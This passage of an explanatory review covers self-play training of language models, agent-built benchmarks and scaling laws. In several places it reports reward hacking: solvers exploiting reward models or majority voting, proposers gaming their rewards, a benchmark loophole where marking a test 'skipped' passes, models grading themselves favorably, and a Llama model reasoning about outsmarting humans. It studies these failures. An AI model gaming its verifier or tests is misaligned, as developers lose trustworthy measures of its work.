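This reward produces a curriculum. Once training has raised the solver's success rate on some kind of problem from 0.26 to 0.8, the expected reward for writing such problems falls from 0.65 to 0.20, so the proposer gets more reward from harder ones. Nobody has to define difficulty, because the solver's success rate measures it.

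### What it achieved in 2025

Zhao and colleagues trained several models this way and tested them on standard coding and math benchmarks. The table compares their best 7-billion-parameter model with others from the same Qwen2.5 family that learned from human problems:

| Model | Human training problems | Coding | Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, before self-play | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
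| The same model after Absolute Zero | None | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1-12k | 12,000 coding problems | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| ORZ | 57,000 math problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Oat-Zero | 8,500 math problems | 45.5 | 44.3 | 44.9 |

Absolute Zero had the best average, but its lead over CodeR1 in coding is negligible, and the best math scores still came from models that had practiced on human math problems. More surprisingly, the model's math score improved by 15.2 points after it had practiced only on Python, while other models trained on code gained an average of 0.65 points in math. Part of the gain may be recovered math ability, since the coding version of Qwen started out worse at math than the ordinary version, but the ordinary version also gained 10.9 points.

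Larger models benefited more, with the average score rising by 5.7 points for the model with 3 billion parameters and 13.2 for the one with 14 billion. Llama 3.1, a weaker model from another family, gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from problems set by humans. It also produced odd reasoning about a plan to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", which Zhao and colleagues cite as a reason to supervise such training.

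### Other verifiers and other sources of problems

Absolute Zero works only for problems whose answers a short program can check. Other systems keep the two roles but change the verifier, the source of problems, or both.

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter verifier than the usual unit tests for a solver that writes whole programs. Unit tests try a program on only a few inputs, so a wrong program can pass them. The proposer instead writes formal specifications, which are mathematical statements about what the output must be for every permitted input. The solver writes a program with a proof, and a checker called Verus accepts it only if the proof establishes that the program meets the specification. Verus sometimes rejects correct programs, so the team trained the solver on accepted programs and never penalized rejected ones.

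With this method, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 36.8% of the problems in the MBPP benchmark with one attempt at each, 9.6 times the 3.8% it reached without newly proposed problems. However, the model had trained on the benchmark's own problems, though not on human solutions. When it started from a different set of problems, it scored 25.3% with newly proposed problems and 11.0% without them. This 2.3-fold gain is better evidence of a general improvement. A proof also guarantees only what the specification requires, so if a specification requires only that the output be a sorted list, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) applies a similarly strict verifier to optimization problems, where mathematical software computes the correct answers.

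Answers to factual questions can't be proved formally, but they can be checked against documents. In *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), the proposer starts with an answer, such as a person's name, and searches Wikipedia for facts from which to build a difficult question. The solver first tries to answer the question using only the documents the proposer found. If it succeeds, the question is considered valid, and the solver then has to answer it again by searching on its own. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Base gained 26.4 points, rising from 22.3% to 48.7%. The version already trained to follow instructions gained 8.0 points, rising from 41.5% to 49.5%, so much of the base model's gain probably came from learning how to use the search tool and present an answer. The method still needs some human data because the proposer's starting answers come from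 public training sets.

In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) gave a model only a topic, such as "algebra word problems". One copy of the model, the proposer, wrote questions, and another, the solver, answered each one several times. The most common answer counted as correct. For programming problems, where a test is easier to write than a solution, the proposer also wrote five unit tests to check the solver's code. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on algebra, and its coding version improved from 32.0% to 39.1% on problems from the contest website Codeforces. But rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the right format raised the algebra score to 55.3%, so only about 5 of the 16 points came from rewarding the most common answer. Chen and colleagues also report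 the best test score at any point in training, which somewhat overstates all the gains.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies self-play to open-ended instructions, which may have no single correct answer. The verifier is a reward model, a language model that predicts how much people would like a response. The proposer, called the challenger, receives the negative of the solver's average reward, so one role gains exactly what the other loses. After self-play, Llama-3.2-3B won 40.6% of comparisons against its original version, compared with 40.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions. The original would win about a third of comparisons against itself, with the rest ties and losses. Adding self-play after the reinforcement learning raised the win rate to 43.1%.

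With this reward, the challenger was asking how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones after 500 rounds. After 1,000 it asked for a submarine that could dive to 100 meters on one scuba tank, and after 1,500 for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. Predicted approval is a poor guide to whether answers to such requests are right. The solver's submarine design put the pressure at 100 meters at about 1,000 times surface pressure, when it is about 11 times.

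### Choosing problems that teach the right thing

Two problems can be equally hard and teach different skills, and a reward that depends only on the success rate cannot tell them apart. *CompassPlay* (2026), from September, instead rewards the proposer for problems that would move the solver toward a chosen target. It uses the gradient $g$ of the solver's loss on a problem, a list of numbers showing how the loss would change with each parameter. Training shifts the parameters a small distance $\eta$ against the gradient. If $L_{\text{ref}}$ is the solver's loss on a set of reference problems and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is its gradient, one such step lowers that loss by

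$$L_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - L_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx \eta\, g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}$$

The dot product also grows when $g$ is merely large, so the reward uses only the angle between the gradients:

$$r = \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g \rVert\, \lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

For example, if a model has two parameters and the reference gradient is (3, 4), a problem with gradient (4, 3) scores 24/25 = 0.96. A problem with gradient (4, −3) scores 0, even if the solver succeeds on both equally often.

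The researchers repeated Absolute Zero's training with this reward, using 32 human-written math problems as the reference. Average scores were 1.5 points higher in coding and 2.7 higher in math than with the original reward. Each figure comes from three runs per method, with standard errors of about 0.4 and 1.8 points, so the coding gain is fairly secure but the math gain is not. Computing the gradients takes time, and when both methods had used 69 GPU-hours, the leads were 1.0 points in coding and 0.7 in math.

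A better reward can only help if it matters which problems the proposer learns to write. Several teams tested this by training the solver alone:

| Experiment | Test | Only the solver trained | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Coding and math | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| *CompassPlay*, with Absolute Zero's reward | Coding | 55.0 | 56.9 |
| *CompassPlay*, with Absolute Zero's reward | Math | 48.0 | 47.7 |
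| Chen and colleagues | Multiplication | 93.4 | 94.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | Codeforces | 34.3 | 39.1 |
| Lu and colleagues | Search questions | 44.2 | 49.5 |

The differences are small in the first four rows. In those experiments the two roles share parameters, so the proposer changes along with the solver even when it gets no reward. In the search experiment the proposer stayed fixed, and the solver was soon answering about 90% of its questions correctly. The solver's scores on two outside benchmarks rose and then fell, which suggests it had overfitted to one kind of question. So the main requirement may be that the problems keep changing as the solver improves. An experiment by Wilf and colleagues fits this. They never trained their proposer and only updated the examples in its prompt, with labels for how hard the solver had found each one. The solver reached 21.0% on one benchmark when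 it was given 1,000 new problems in a single batch, and 42.3% when the same number was spread over five rounds.

### Unsolvable and ambiguous problems

Absolute Zero gives no reward for impossible problems, but a bad problem can still get through if the solver sometimes matches its supposed answer. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a good reward is enough or whether the system also needs a gate, a check that keeps bad problems out of the training data. Their gate admitted a Python program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. They rewarded the solver either for correct answers or for agreeing with its other answers to the same problem. They also repeated the experiment in a small artificial language in which every program has exactly one output.

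| Solver's reward | Gate | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Correct answers | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Correct answers | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |

With the gate, the solver learned almost as much when rewarded for agreement as when rewarded for correct answers. Without it, training on Python collapsed under both rewards. The data filled with programs whose outputs no solver could learn to predict, because they depended on random internal settings, on how Python displays decimals, or on side effects. In the artificial language, which rules out such programs, the solver rewarded for correct answers stayed near its starting level.

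These results strongly support filtering, but they may understate how much the reward matters. The proposer's reward in this study was one minus the solver's success rate, apparently without Absolute Zero's exception for problems the solver never gets right. That would have encouraged the proposer to set impossible problems in the runs without a gate.

Search Self-play also rewards its proposer whenever the solver fails, so the proposer could benefit from writing questions with no correct answer. The document check prevents this. When Lu and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 49.5% on simple questions and from 41.6% to 36.7% on questions that combine several facts. The proposer could still exploit the check with vague questions, such as which of several people was born first. That question is easy to answer from five biographies but impossible without them, because it doesn't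 identify the people. The team therefore mixed unrelated documents into the check so that vague questions would fail it. Adding four unrelated documents raised the two scores by 1.5 and 3.4 points, but adding one did not help and adding seven made the results slightly worse, so the evidence for this remedy is thin.

### A solver that exploits its verifier

The solver can also raise its reward without giving better answers. With one reward model, Kuba and colleagues found that their solver had started answering most requests in Python, whether or not that made sense. They had the original model rate each exchange on seven points, such as clarity and usefulness, and added this score to the rewards for both roles. When self-play started from the original model, the extra score made little difference, with a win rate of 40.1% without it and 40.6% with it. The score mattered more when self-play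 followed ordinary reinforcement learning. Without it, the win rate fell slightly, to 40.0%, and with it the rate rose to 43.1%. The team also switched to a different reward model, because higher rewards from the first had not led to better results on the benchmark.

Majority voting has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that if most of the solver's answers contain the same mistake, training reinforces it. In one of their examples, the proposer asked for 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, and the solver rounded 3.69 down to 3 and answered 235 instead of about 235.69. If most attempts round down, majority voting will treat 235 as the correct answer.

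In the ungated runs of Pu and colleagues, this effect dominated within about 200 training steps. The solver's answers agreed almost perfectly with each other and were almost always wrong. Ambiguous problems earned higher rewards than clear ones because they were the easiest to agree on. Giving the proposer access to correct answers sped up the collapse, because its neater problems made agreement easier.

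When Pu and colleagues let the gate pass 5% of the programs that should have failed, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on the training problems grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Validation accuracy did not fall until the gate passed a much larger share, so a developer who watched only that score would have noticed the problem late.

Where strict verification is available, it largely removes this danger. When Wilf and colleagues trained on every program the solver wrote, whether or not Verus accepted it, single-attempt scores on their three benchmarks fell by about half.

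### Narrowing topics

The rules of a game lead both players into new positions, but nothing requires a proposer to vary its problems. According to *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), proposers drift toward neat, familiar tasks like those in their original training data and neglect rare but demanding ones, such as subtle metaphors. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that the variety of problems stops growing early in training, about when the solver stops improving.

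The simplest remedy is to show the proposer a changing selection of earlier problems and ask for something different. When Zhao and colleagues used a fixed prompt instead, math scores fell by about 5 points and coding scores by 1. Wilf and colleagues found that fixed examples reduced the share of unique problems from 45% to 29% and average performance by 10.6%. Asking for variety alone seems to work less well. Chen and colleagues had a model write 6,400 arithmetic problems in advance, with instructions to cover a wide range of difficulty. These problems were less varied than those written one at a time during training, and the solver learned less from them.

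A reward can also narrow the range of problems proposed. In a second experiment, *CompassPlay* applied its gradient reward to theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reference gradient came from that proof. The surest way to match it was therefore to propose the theorem again with different variable names. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies. The researchers then multiplied the reward by a novelty factor, equal to one minus the overlap in wording between the new theorem and the old one, and the share of near-copies fell below 0.5%.

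Rewarding the proposer only for novelty, however, led to about 8 fewer target theorems proved on average than rewarding it for difficulty, while the combined reward led to about 14 more. The combined reward also reached the difficulty reward's final total with 40% fewer GPU-hours, but progress was slow by then. After 150 rounds, 2,031 of 3,323 theorems had been proved with the combined reward and 2,010 with the difficulty reward. Each method had only one run.

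### Why gains level off

Improvement from self-play slows and often stops, though in principle it could continue indefinitely. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same 3,323 Lean theorems for about 200 rounds, longer than most earlier studies. They found that the proposer had learned to write problems that were difficult only because they were convoluted. Late in training, more than 80% of its theorems ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or". The solver proved these theorems just often enough to earn the proposer a reward, but they did not help the solver with the theorems it was supposed to learn to prove.

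The team made two changes. The proposer now had to write a simpler problem related to a specific theorem that the solver had not yet proved. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scored each problem for relevance and clarity, and the proposer's reward became

$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$$

where $R_{\text{solve}}$ resembles Absolute Zero's reward but also gives nothing for the easiest 30% of problems. Multiplying the two scores means that a problem has to be both hard enough and useful. The share of theorems ending in alternatives then stayed close to its level in the original set.

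The system passed the estimated ceiling of the best ordinary reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own estimated ceiling was 7% higher. The team estimated these ceilings by extending fitted curves, which varied by about 1.1% when it left out some of the data. After 200 rounds, the small model had proved more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion parameters, but it had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem, compared with four for the larger model.

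The Guide also depended on human judgment. Before the main experiment, Bailey and colleagues did a long trial run, read the generated problems, and rewrote the Guide's instructions whenever they found a new flaw.

The solver can also cause gains to level off. With a common form of reinforcement learning, the solver's attempts at a problem became nearly identical. If all eight attempts always succeed or fail together, the proposer gets no reward and therefore no signal about which problems are useful. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by training the solver only on correct proofs of problems that it solved no more than half the time. In tests without self-play, a solver trained this way also proved more theorems than solvers trained with the two other kinds of reinforcement learning they tried.

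## Can agents build the benchmarks that test models?

A benchmark has less room for error than a self-play system, which can tolerate some bad problems because its problems only have to help the solver learn. If a tenth of a benchmark's answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, and a model that makes the same mistakes as the answer key scores higher. People have usually built benchmarks by hand, which is slow, and new models often outgrow them within months. In three systems from October 2026, agents did most of this work.

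### What a benchmark item needs

Each benchmark task, called an item, needs a clear instruction, an environment with the right files and software, and a correct answer or a program that scores the result. It also has to distinguish between models, which it can't do if all of them solve it or none do.

Even an item of medium difficulty can be useless. Suppose four models score 80, 70, 40 and 30 on the rest of a benchmark, and two of them solve a new item. If the two strongest models solve it, the correlation between solving the item and scores on the rest of the benchmark is 0.97. If the two weakest solve it, the correlation is −0.97, and the answer key is probably wrong. Test designers call this correlation the item's discrimination.

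In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had language models write about 16,700 questions and gave them to a panel of at least ten models. GPT-5-mini wrote the best questions, with 3.5% faulty and an average discrimination (how well a question separates stronger models from weaker ones) of 0.30. For Qwen3-Next, the figures were 14.1% and 0.19. Across six question writers, those with more faulty questions tended to have lower discrimination (a correlation of −0.62), even though the team had removed the faulty questions it detected. Some tests apparently look hard mainly because they are unclear. Models that were better at answering questions were only slightly more likely to be better at writing them (a correlation of 0.37), but both correlations rest on very few models.

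### From a specification to a packaged task

Bouzenia and Pradel (2026), in *BenchMeUp*, wrote specifications for four software-engineering benchmarks and had agents build 50 items for each. One benchmark was for program repair, in which a tool receives a program with a real bug and has to fix it. Its item SOS-7d7043d came about like this:

1. *Rules.* The specification called for bugs from popular, actively maintained Java projects. A language model turned this into search rules, such as at least 100 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and wrote a plan for building the items. A second model reviewed both for gaps and ambiguities.
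2. *Search.* An agent searched GitHub and found a change described as "Fix bug with observation identifier becoming too long". The change contained both a repair and a test. A script confirmed that it existed.
3. *Construction.* Another agent separated the repair from the test and added the test to the old, buggy program. It also wrote scripts to build the program and run the test.
4. *Replay.* Ordinary code ran these scripts in a fresh container, an isolated environment with nothing left over from the agent's work. The test had to fail on the buggy program and pass on the repaired one. The scoring scripts had to accept the developers' repair and reject an empty one.
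5. *Packaging.* The system gave the item the same commands as all the others and repeated the checks through those commands.

Of the 198 items that the agents finished, 108 had failed replay at least once, most often because a program relied on something the agent had left in its own environment.

| Benchmark | Candidates tried | Built | Packaged | Usable with existing tools | Met all criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
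| Program repair | 106 | 50 | 50 | 47 | 47 |
| Reproducing reported bugs | 88 | 50 | 49 | 46 | 39 |
| Compiler tuning | 52 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 |
| Fixing code-quality warnings | 86 | 48 | 47 | 46 | 45 |
| Total | 332 | 198 | 196 | 189 | 180 |

Each item took 36 minutes and cost $0.79 on average. The program-repair items also distinguished between models. One repair tool produced plausible fixes for 37 of the 47 usable bugs with GPT-5-mini and for 22 with the smaller GPT-5-nano.

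OpenAI's coding agent Codex delivered 200 items from the same specifications, but only 10 met all the criteria. It chose projects from memory, and two thirds of its otherwise complete items did not build. The comparison somewhat favors BenchMeUp because it used Claude Opus 5 for searching and planning, while Codex used only the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Some items ran successfully but were still invalid. Bouzenia and Pradel inspected 40 items by hand and rejected three, all from the bug-reproduction benchmark. In two, the agent had written its own description of the bug instead of using the original report. In the third, the test exercised code unrelated to the report. Six of the 40 items also had a loophole in the command that gives the overall verdict. For example, a patch that marks the test as "skipped" leaves no failing test, so the command accepts it. An agent that games its metric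 could exploit such loopholes. Replay had missed them because it covered only the cases in the plan.

### Running, being right and measuring the right thing

Saying a benchmark item "works" can mean that it runs, that its answer is right, or that it measures the intended ability. An item can run and have the right answer without measuring that ability.

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether agents can tell a real improvement from seed noise. One item gives the validation losses of two training recipes and asks whether the evidence shows that either is better:

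| Recipe | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.281 | 3.279 | 3.280 | 3.280 |
| B | 3.271 | 3.269 | 3.270 | 3.270 |

The file opens, the scoring program works, and the expected answer, B, is correct, since the difference is about 12 times its standard error. But an agent that knows nothing about seed noise would also answer B, because B has the lower average, so the item measures only arithmetic.

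A second item could detect such an agent. Suppose A's losses are 3.284, 3.276 and 3.280, and B's are 3.281, 3.275 and 3.278. B's average is again lower, by 0.002, but this is less than one standard error of the difference, so the right answer is that the evidence doesn't show a difference. An agent has to consider the noise to get both items right.

Social scientists use the term "construct" for an ability that no one can measure directly, and they check whether test scores follow the pattern expected if the test measures that ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks. If both measure mathematical skill, models' scores on the two should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a history quiz. Otherwise the benchmarks may measure only some general skill at benchmarks. According to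 *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), researchers also need a theoretical reason for their choice of items and scoring rules.

In the automated pipeline described in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), the agent writes down the construct, meaning what the benchmark is supposed to measure, before it creates any tasks. It then works out several ways of measuring the construct and picks one. A language model later rates the benchmark's construct validity, but this rating is a judgment about the tasks, and only scores from many models can show whether the tasks behave as expected.

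### Making scientific tasks harder

In *AutoSciBench*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had agents write data-analysis tasks in computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging. The agent starts with a concept, which names the kind of data and the analysis a task should require. It turns this into a recipe for obtaining the data, computing the answer and wording the question without revealing the method. After the agent builds the task, the same model tries to solve it three times. If the task is ambiguous or any attempt succeeds, the agent revises the recipe, and after four failed revisions it changes the concept. This continues for up to ten rounds. The agent uses lessons from earlier tasks when it proposes new ones.

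In one task, the solver had to work out how many original molecular barcodes a set of DNA sequences came from. At first, it could just count the distinct sequences. The agent then added errors like those in real sequencing data, so some distinct sequences came from the same barcode. The solver missed this in all three attempts.

Ten models averaged 79.8% on an existing biology benchmark and 57.4% on the one that Claude Opus 4.8 built. In materials science, they averaged 95.7% on the existing benchmark and 70.2% on Opus 4.8's. GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks were easier than Opus 4.8's, with averages of 74.1% in biology and 77.6% in materials science. The clinical imaging results have no comparable human baseline.

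Low scores alone don't show that a benchmark is good, because this procedure looks for tasks on which every attempt fails, and a wrong answer key also causes that. The newer GPT-6 Astra matched 94% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers across the three fields, so few of those can be wrong unless the two models share mistakes. No model averaged above 82% on Opus 4.8's tasks, but some of that difficulty may come from ambiguity. Two models rated how clearly the answers could be checked, and gave Opus 4.8's materials tasks 3.5 out of 5 and the human ones 4.8. The generated benchmarks got higher overall quality ratings in all three fields, but the two models that wrote them also did the rating.

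These tasks also cost far more than BenchMeUp's items, at $22 to $58 each with Opus 4.8 and $110 to $114 each with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Predicting expensive tests with cheap ones

A single run of some agent benchmarks costs tens of thousands of dollars. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EVALBUILDER*, asked whether agents could build cheap tests that rank models in the same order. Five agents each had 16 hours to write roughly 50 tasks and a program to score them. They did this once for SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software problems, and once for Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks. The agents saw the results of seven models. The team withheld the results of three others and collected new answers from all ten models at the end.

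The main measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of model pairs that the cheap test puts in the right order:

$$\text{PAcc} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(m,n)\in P} \mathbb{1}\big[(\hat r_m-\hat r_n)(r_m-r_n)>0\big]$$

Here $r_m$ is model $m$'s score on the expensive benchmark, $\hat r_m$ is its score on the cheap one, and $P$ contains every pair of models whose scores on the expensive benchmark differ. The bracket equals 1 when both benchmarks give the same model the higher score. Random rankings average 50%.

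| Agent that built the test | Terminal-Bench, all pairs | Terminal-Bench, pairs with a held-out model | SWE-bench, all pairs | SWE-bench, pairs with a held-out model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 75% | 60% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62% | 58% | 40% | 14% |
| GLM-5.2 | 49% | 58% | 57% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 42% | 62% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44% | 33% | 43% | 32% |

The ten tests averaged 53%. With only ten models to rank, the scores of random orderings have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so even the best result, 69%, could be luck. Zhu and colleagues see promise in the stronger agents but conclude that these tests cannot yet replace the expensive ones.

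DeepSeek-V4-Pro's test for SWE-bench ordered 70% of model pairs correctly when the agent had seen both models, but only 14% when at least one was new, which shows the danger of tuning a test to known models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's test came within three points of the real SWE-bench scores on average but still put most pairs in the wrong order, which can happen when the real scores lie close together. The cheap tasks may also measure different abilities from the expensive benchmarks, because they called for a single response, while the benchmarks let an agent run commands and correct its mistakes.

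### Keeping a benchmark up to date

Opus 5 scored 19.5 points higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on tasks that Opus 4.8 had made difficult for itself, so even a benchmark built to be hard needs regular replacement. Benchmarks used inside companies must also keep up with changes in the work. *Continuous Benchmark Generation for Evaluating Enterprise-scale LLM Agents* (Saxena, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's move of its services to a new platform, which took developers 20 to 25 weeks per service. To build a benchmark, developers wrote a short document about each kind of change. A pipeline then searched the code of finished migrations for matching edits, using keywords or search patterns that a language model wrote. When a requirement changes, a developer can edit the document and generate the benchmark again.

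The team tried this with 137 documents and four services. Every edit the pipeline selected also appeared in the benchmarks developers had made by hand, but the pipeline found only 25% to 67% of the edits in those benchmarks. The team attributes some of the difference to obsolete files in the handmade benchmarks. If any of the other missing edits were necessary, an agent could leave them out and still get a full score.

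People still do much of the checking. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026), an agent produced 100 test cases in four to five days, including one or two days of human review. The solutions had already passed formal verification, so the reviewers mainly considered whether the automatic checks were valid and the cases meaningful. *AutoGym* (2026) reports that its generated test environments separated strong models from weak ones and passed an independent quality certification.

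### Models as auditors

Models can also look for faults in benchmarks that people have made. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a system that gives a language model an item's instruction, reference solution, scoring script and environment settings, and has it look for contradictions between them. People often miss these contradictions because they review each part separately, or because whoever wrote the solution forgets that others don't know the choices behind it.

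The team tried it on ScienceAgentBench, whose 102 tasks had already been through several rounds of expert review. It found 12 faults, and the benchmark's authors confirmed all of them. In one task, the reference solution read a different data file from the one named in the instruction. In another, the instruction required chemical structures in a text notation called SMILES, but the scoring script looked for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so a correct answer would fail.

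The audit itself discovered these 12, so they can't be used to measure how many faults the system misses. A better test used 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench. Experts had separately revised 17 of these, fixing 24 distinct problems. Five models together identified 20 of the 24 exactly and three more in part. This audit cost $14.38 in total and took less than 12 minutes.

The models reported 383 findings, many of them duplicates, and 272 matched no expert revision. Tu and colleagues reviewed those 272 in under an hour and judged 24 to be strong candidates for real inconsistencies, which fell into five clusters. In one task, the reference solution dropped two samples that the instruction never mentioned. All five models noticed this discrepancy, which the experts had missed.

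An audit of this kind mostly checks whether an item is consistent, so it could easily pass the invented item about recipes A and B, whose instruction, data, answer and scoring program all agree.

### Do models write tests that favor themselves?

A model that writes a test may produce problems it handles well, and if it also grades the answers, it may score its own style higher. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured both effects in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language in several languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three then translated the texts into English. Each model ranked itself first on average when it graded translations of the texts it had written.

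The table shows how many places higher each model ranked on its own test than on the tests of the other two, in a ranking of three:

| Model | Wrote the texts, separate program graded | Wrote the texts and graded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

Each model's texts resembled one another even when the topics differed, which probably made them easier for that model to translate. The bias was smaller on the 50 most varied texts than on the 50 least varied. It also mostly disappeared when the models wrote in English, where their texts were more varied. On chatbot questions in English and Korean, Gemini and Claude showed almost no bias, but GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places too high.

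Objective scoring seems to limit the advantage models have on questions written by models in their own family. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, fixed rules graded 78% of the answers, and this advantage was only modest overall, although it varied by family and subject.

The results of Kim and colleagues reveal the opposite bias, which comes from refining tasks until the writer fails. These are average accuracies across the three fields:

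| Solver | Tasks by Claude Opus 4.8 | Tasks by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.8% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.5% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.3% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.3% | 82.3% |
| Average of ten models | 66.2% | 75.4% |

Opus 4.8 scored 3.9 points below average on the tasks it wrote and 6.9 points above average on those GPT-5.6 Sol wrote. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better, relative to the average, on Opus 4.8's tasks than on its own. A benchmark built this way is therefore unfair to the model that built it. Among the newer models, Opus 5 came first on the Claude-written tasks and GPT-6 Astra came first on the GPT-written ones. This could mean that models have an advantage on tasks written by their own family, but Opus 5 led by only one point.

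Another part of the objection is that a model might be unable to test for abilities it lacks. A model can still set a task it cannot solve if it made the data and so knows the answer. The agent that wrote the barcode task, for example, knew the number of barcodes because it had planted the sequencing errors itself. But a model can only plant difficulties that it thinks of. BenchMeUp largely avoids this limit by taking its bugs and fixes from human developers.

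Using several models catches more problems because they miss different ones. In the BIXBench audit, the best single model identified 13 of the 24 problems exactly, compared with 20 for all five together. None of them flagged that one question left the meaning of "frequency ratio" unclear.

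## Can agents discover scaling laws?

The agents in *EVALBUILDER* tried to predict the results of expensive tests from cheap ones. Scaling laws similarly predict a large model's loss from the losses of smaller ones. A company that can afford to train its largest model only once has to choose the model's size and the amount of data beforehand, so it decides which small models to train, finds a formula that fits their losses and extrapolates from it. By October 2026, agents were fairly good at finding formulas in data that others had collected, but much less reliable when they also had to choose the experiments.

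### The standard law

The best-known law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 language models:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The $N$ term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the $D$ term is the extra loss from limited training data. The five constants come from fitting the formula to finished runs.

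*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the law to 240 of these runs and got $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $\alpha = 0.3478$, $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. With these values, doubling the number of parameters shrinks the size term by 21%, and doubling the number of tokens shrinks the data term by 22%, but neither changes $E$.

Training takes about $C = 6ND$ arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to train on less text. These are three ways to spend $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations:

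| Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 billion | 5.6 trillion | 0.132 | 0.045 | 1.994 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 280 billion | 350 billion | 0.050 | 0.125 | 1.992 |

To find the best split, replace $D$ with $C/(6N)$ and look for the $N$ at which the loss stops falling. At that point

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

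so a slightly larger model would gain exactly as much as it lost by training on less text. Solving for $N$ and $D$ gives

$$N_{\text{opt}} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}},\qquad D_{\text{opt}} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}},\qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

For the budget in the table, the best model has about 73 billion parameters and is trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. Since $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, both exponents are close to one half, so ten times the compute calls for roughly three times as many parameters and tokens. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), the best number of tokens per parameter is proportional to $C^{(\alpha-\beta)/(\alpha+\beta)}$. With the constants above, a thousandfold increase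 in compute would lower this ratio by 16%.

In an earlier law, published in 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times as large and using only 1.8 times as much text for every tenfold increase in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and was trained with the same amount of compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers now deliberately train on well over 20 tokens per parameter because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

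### Fitting the constants

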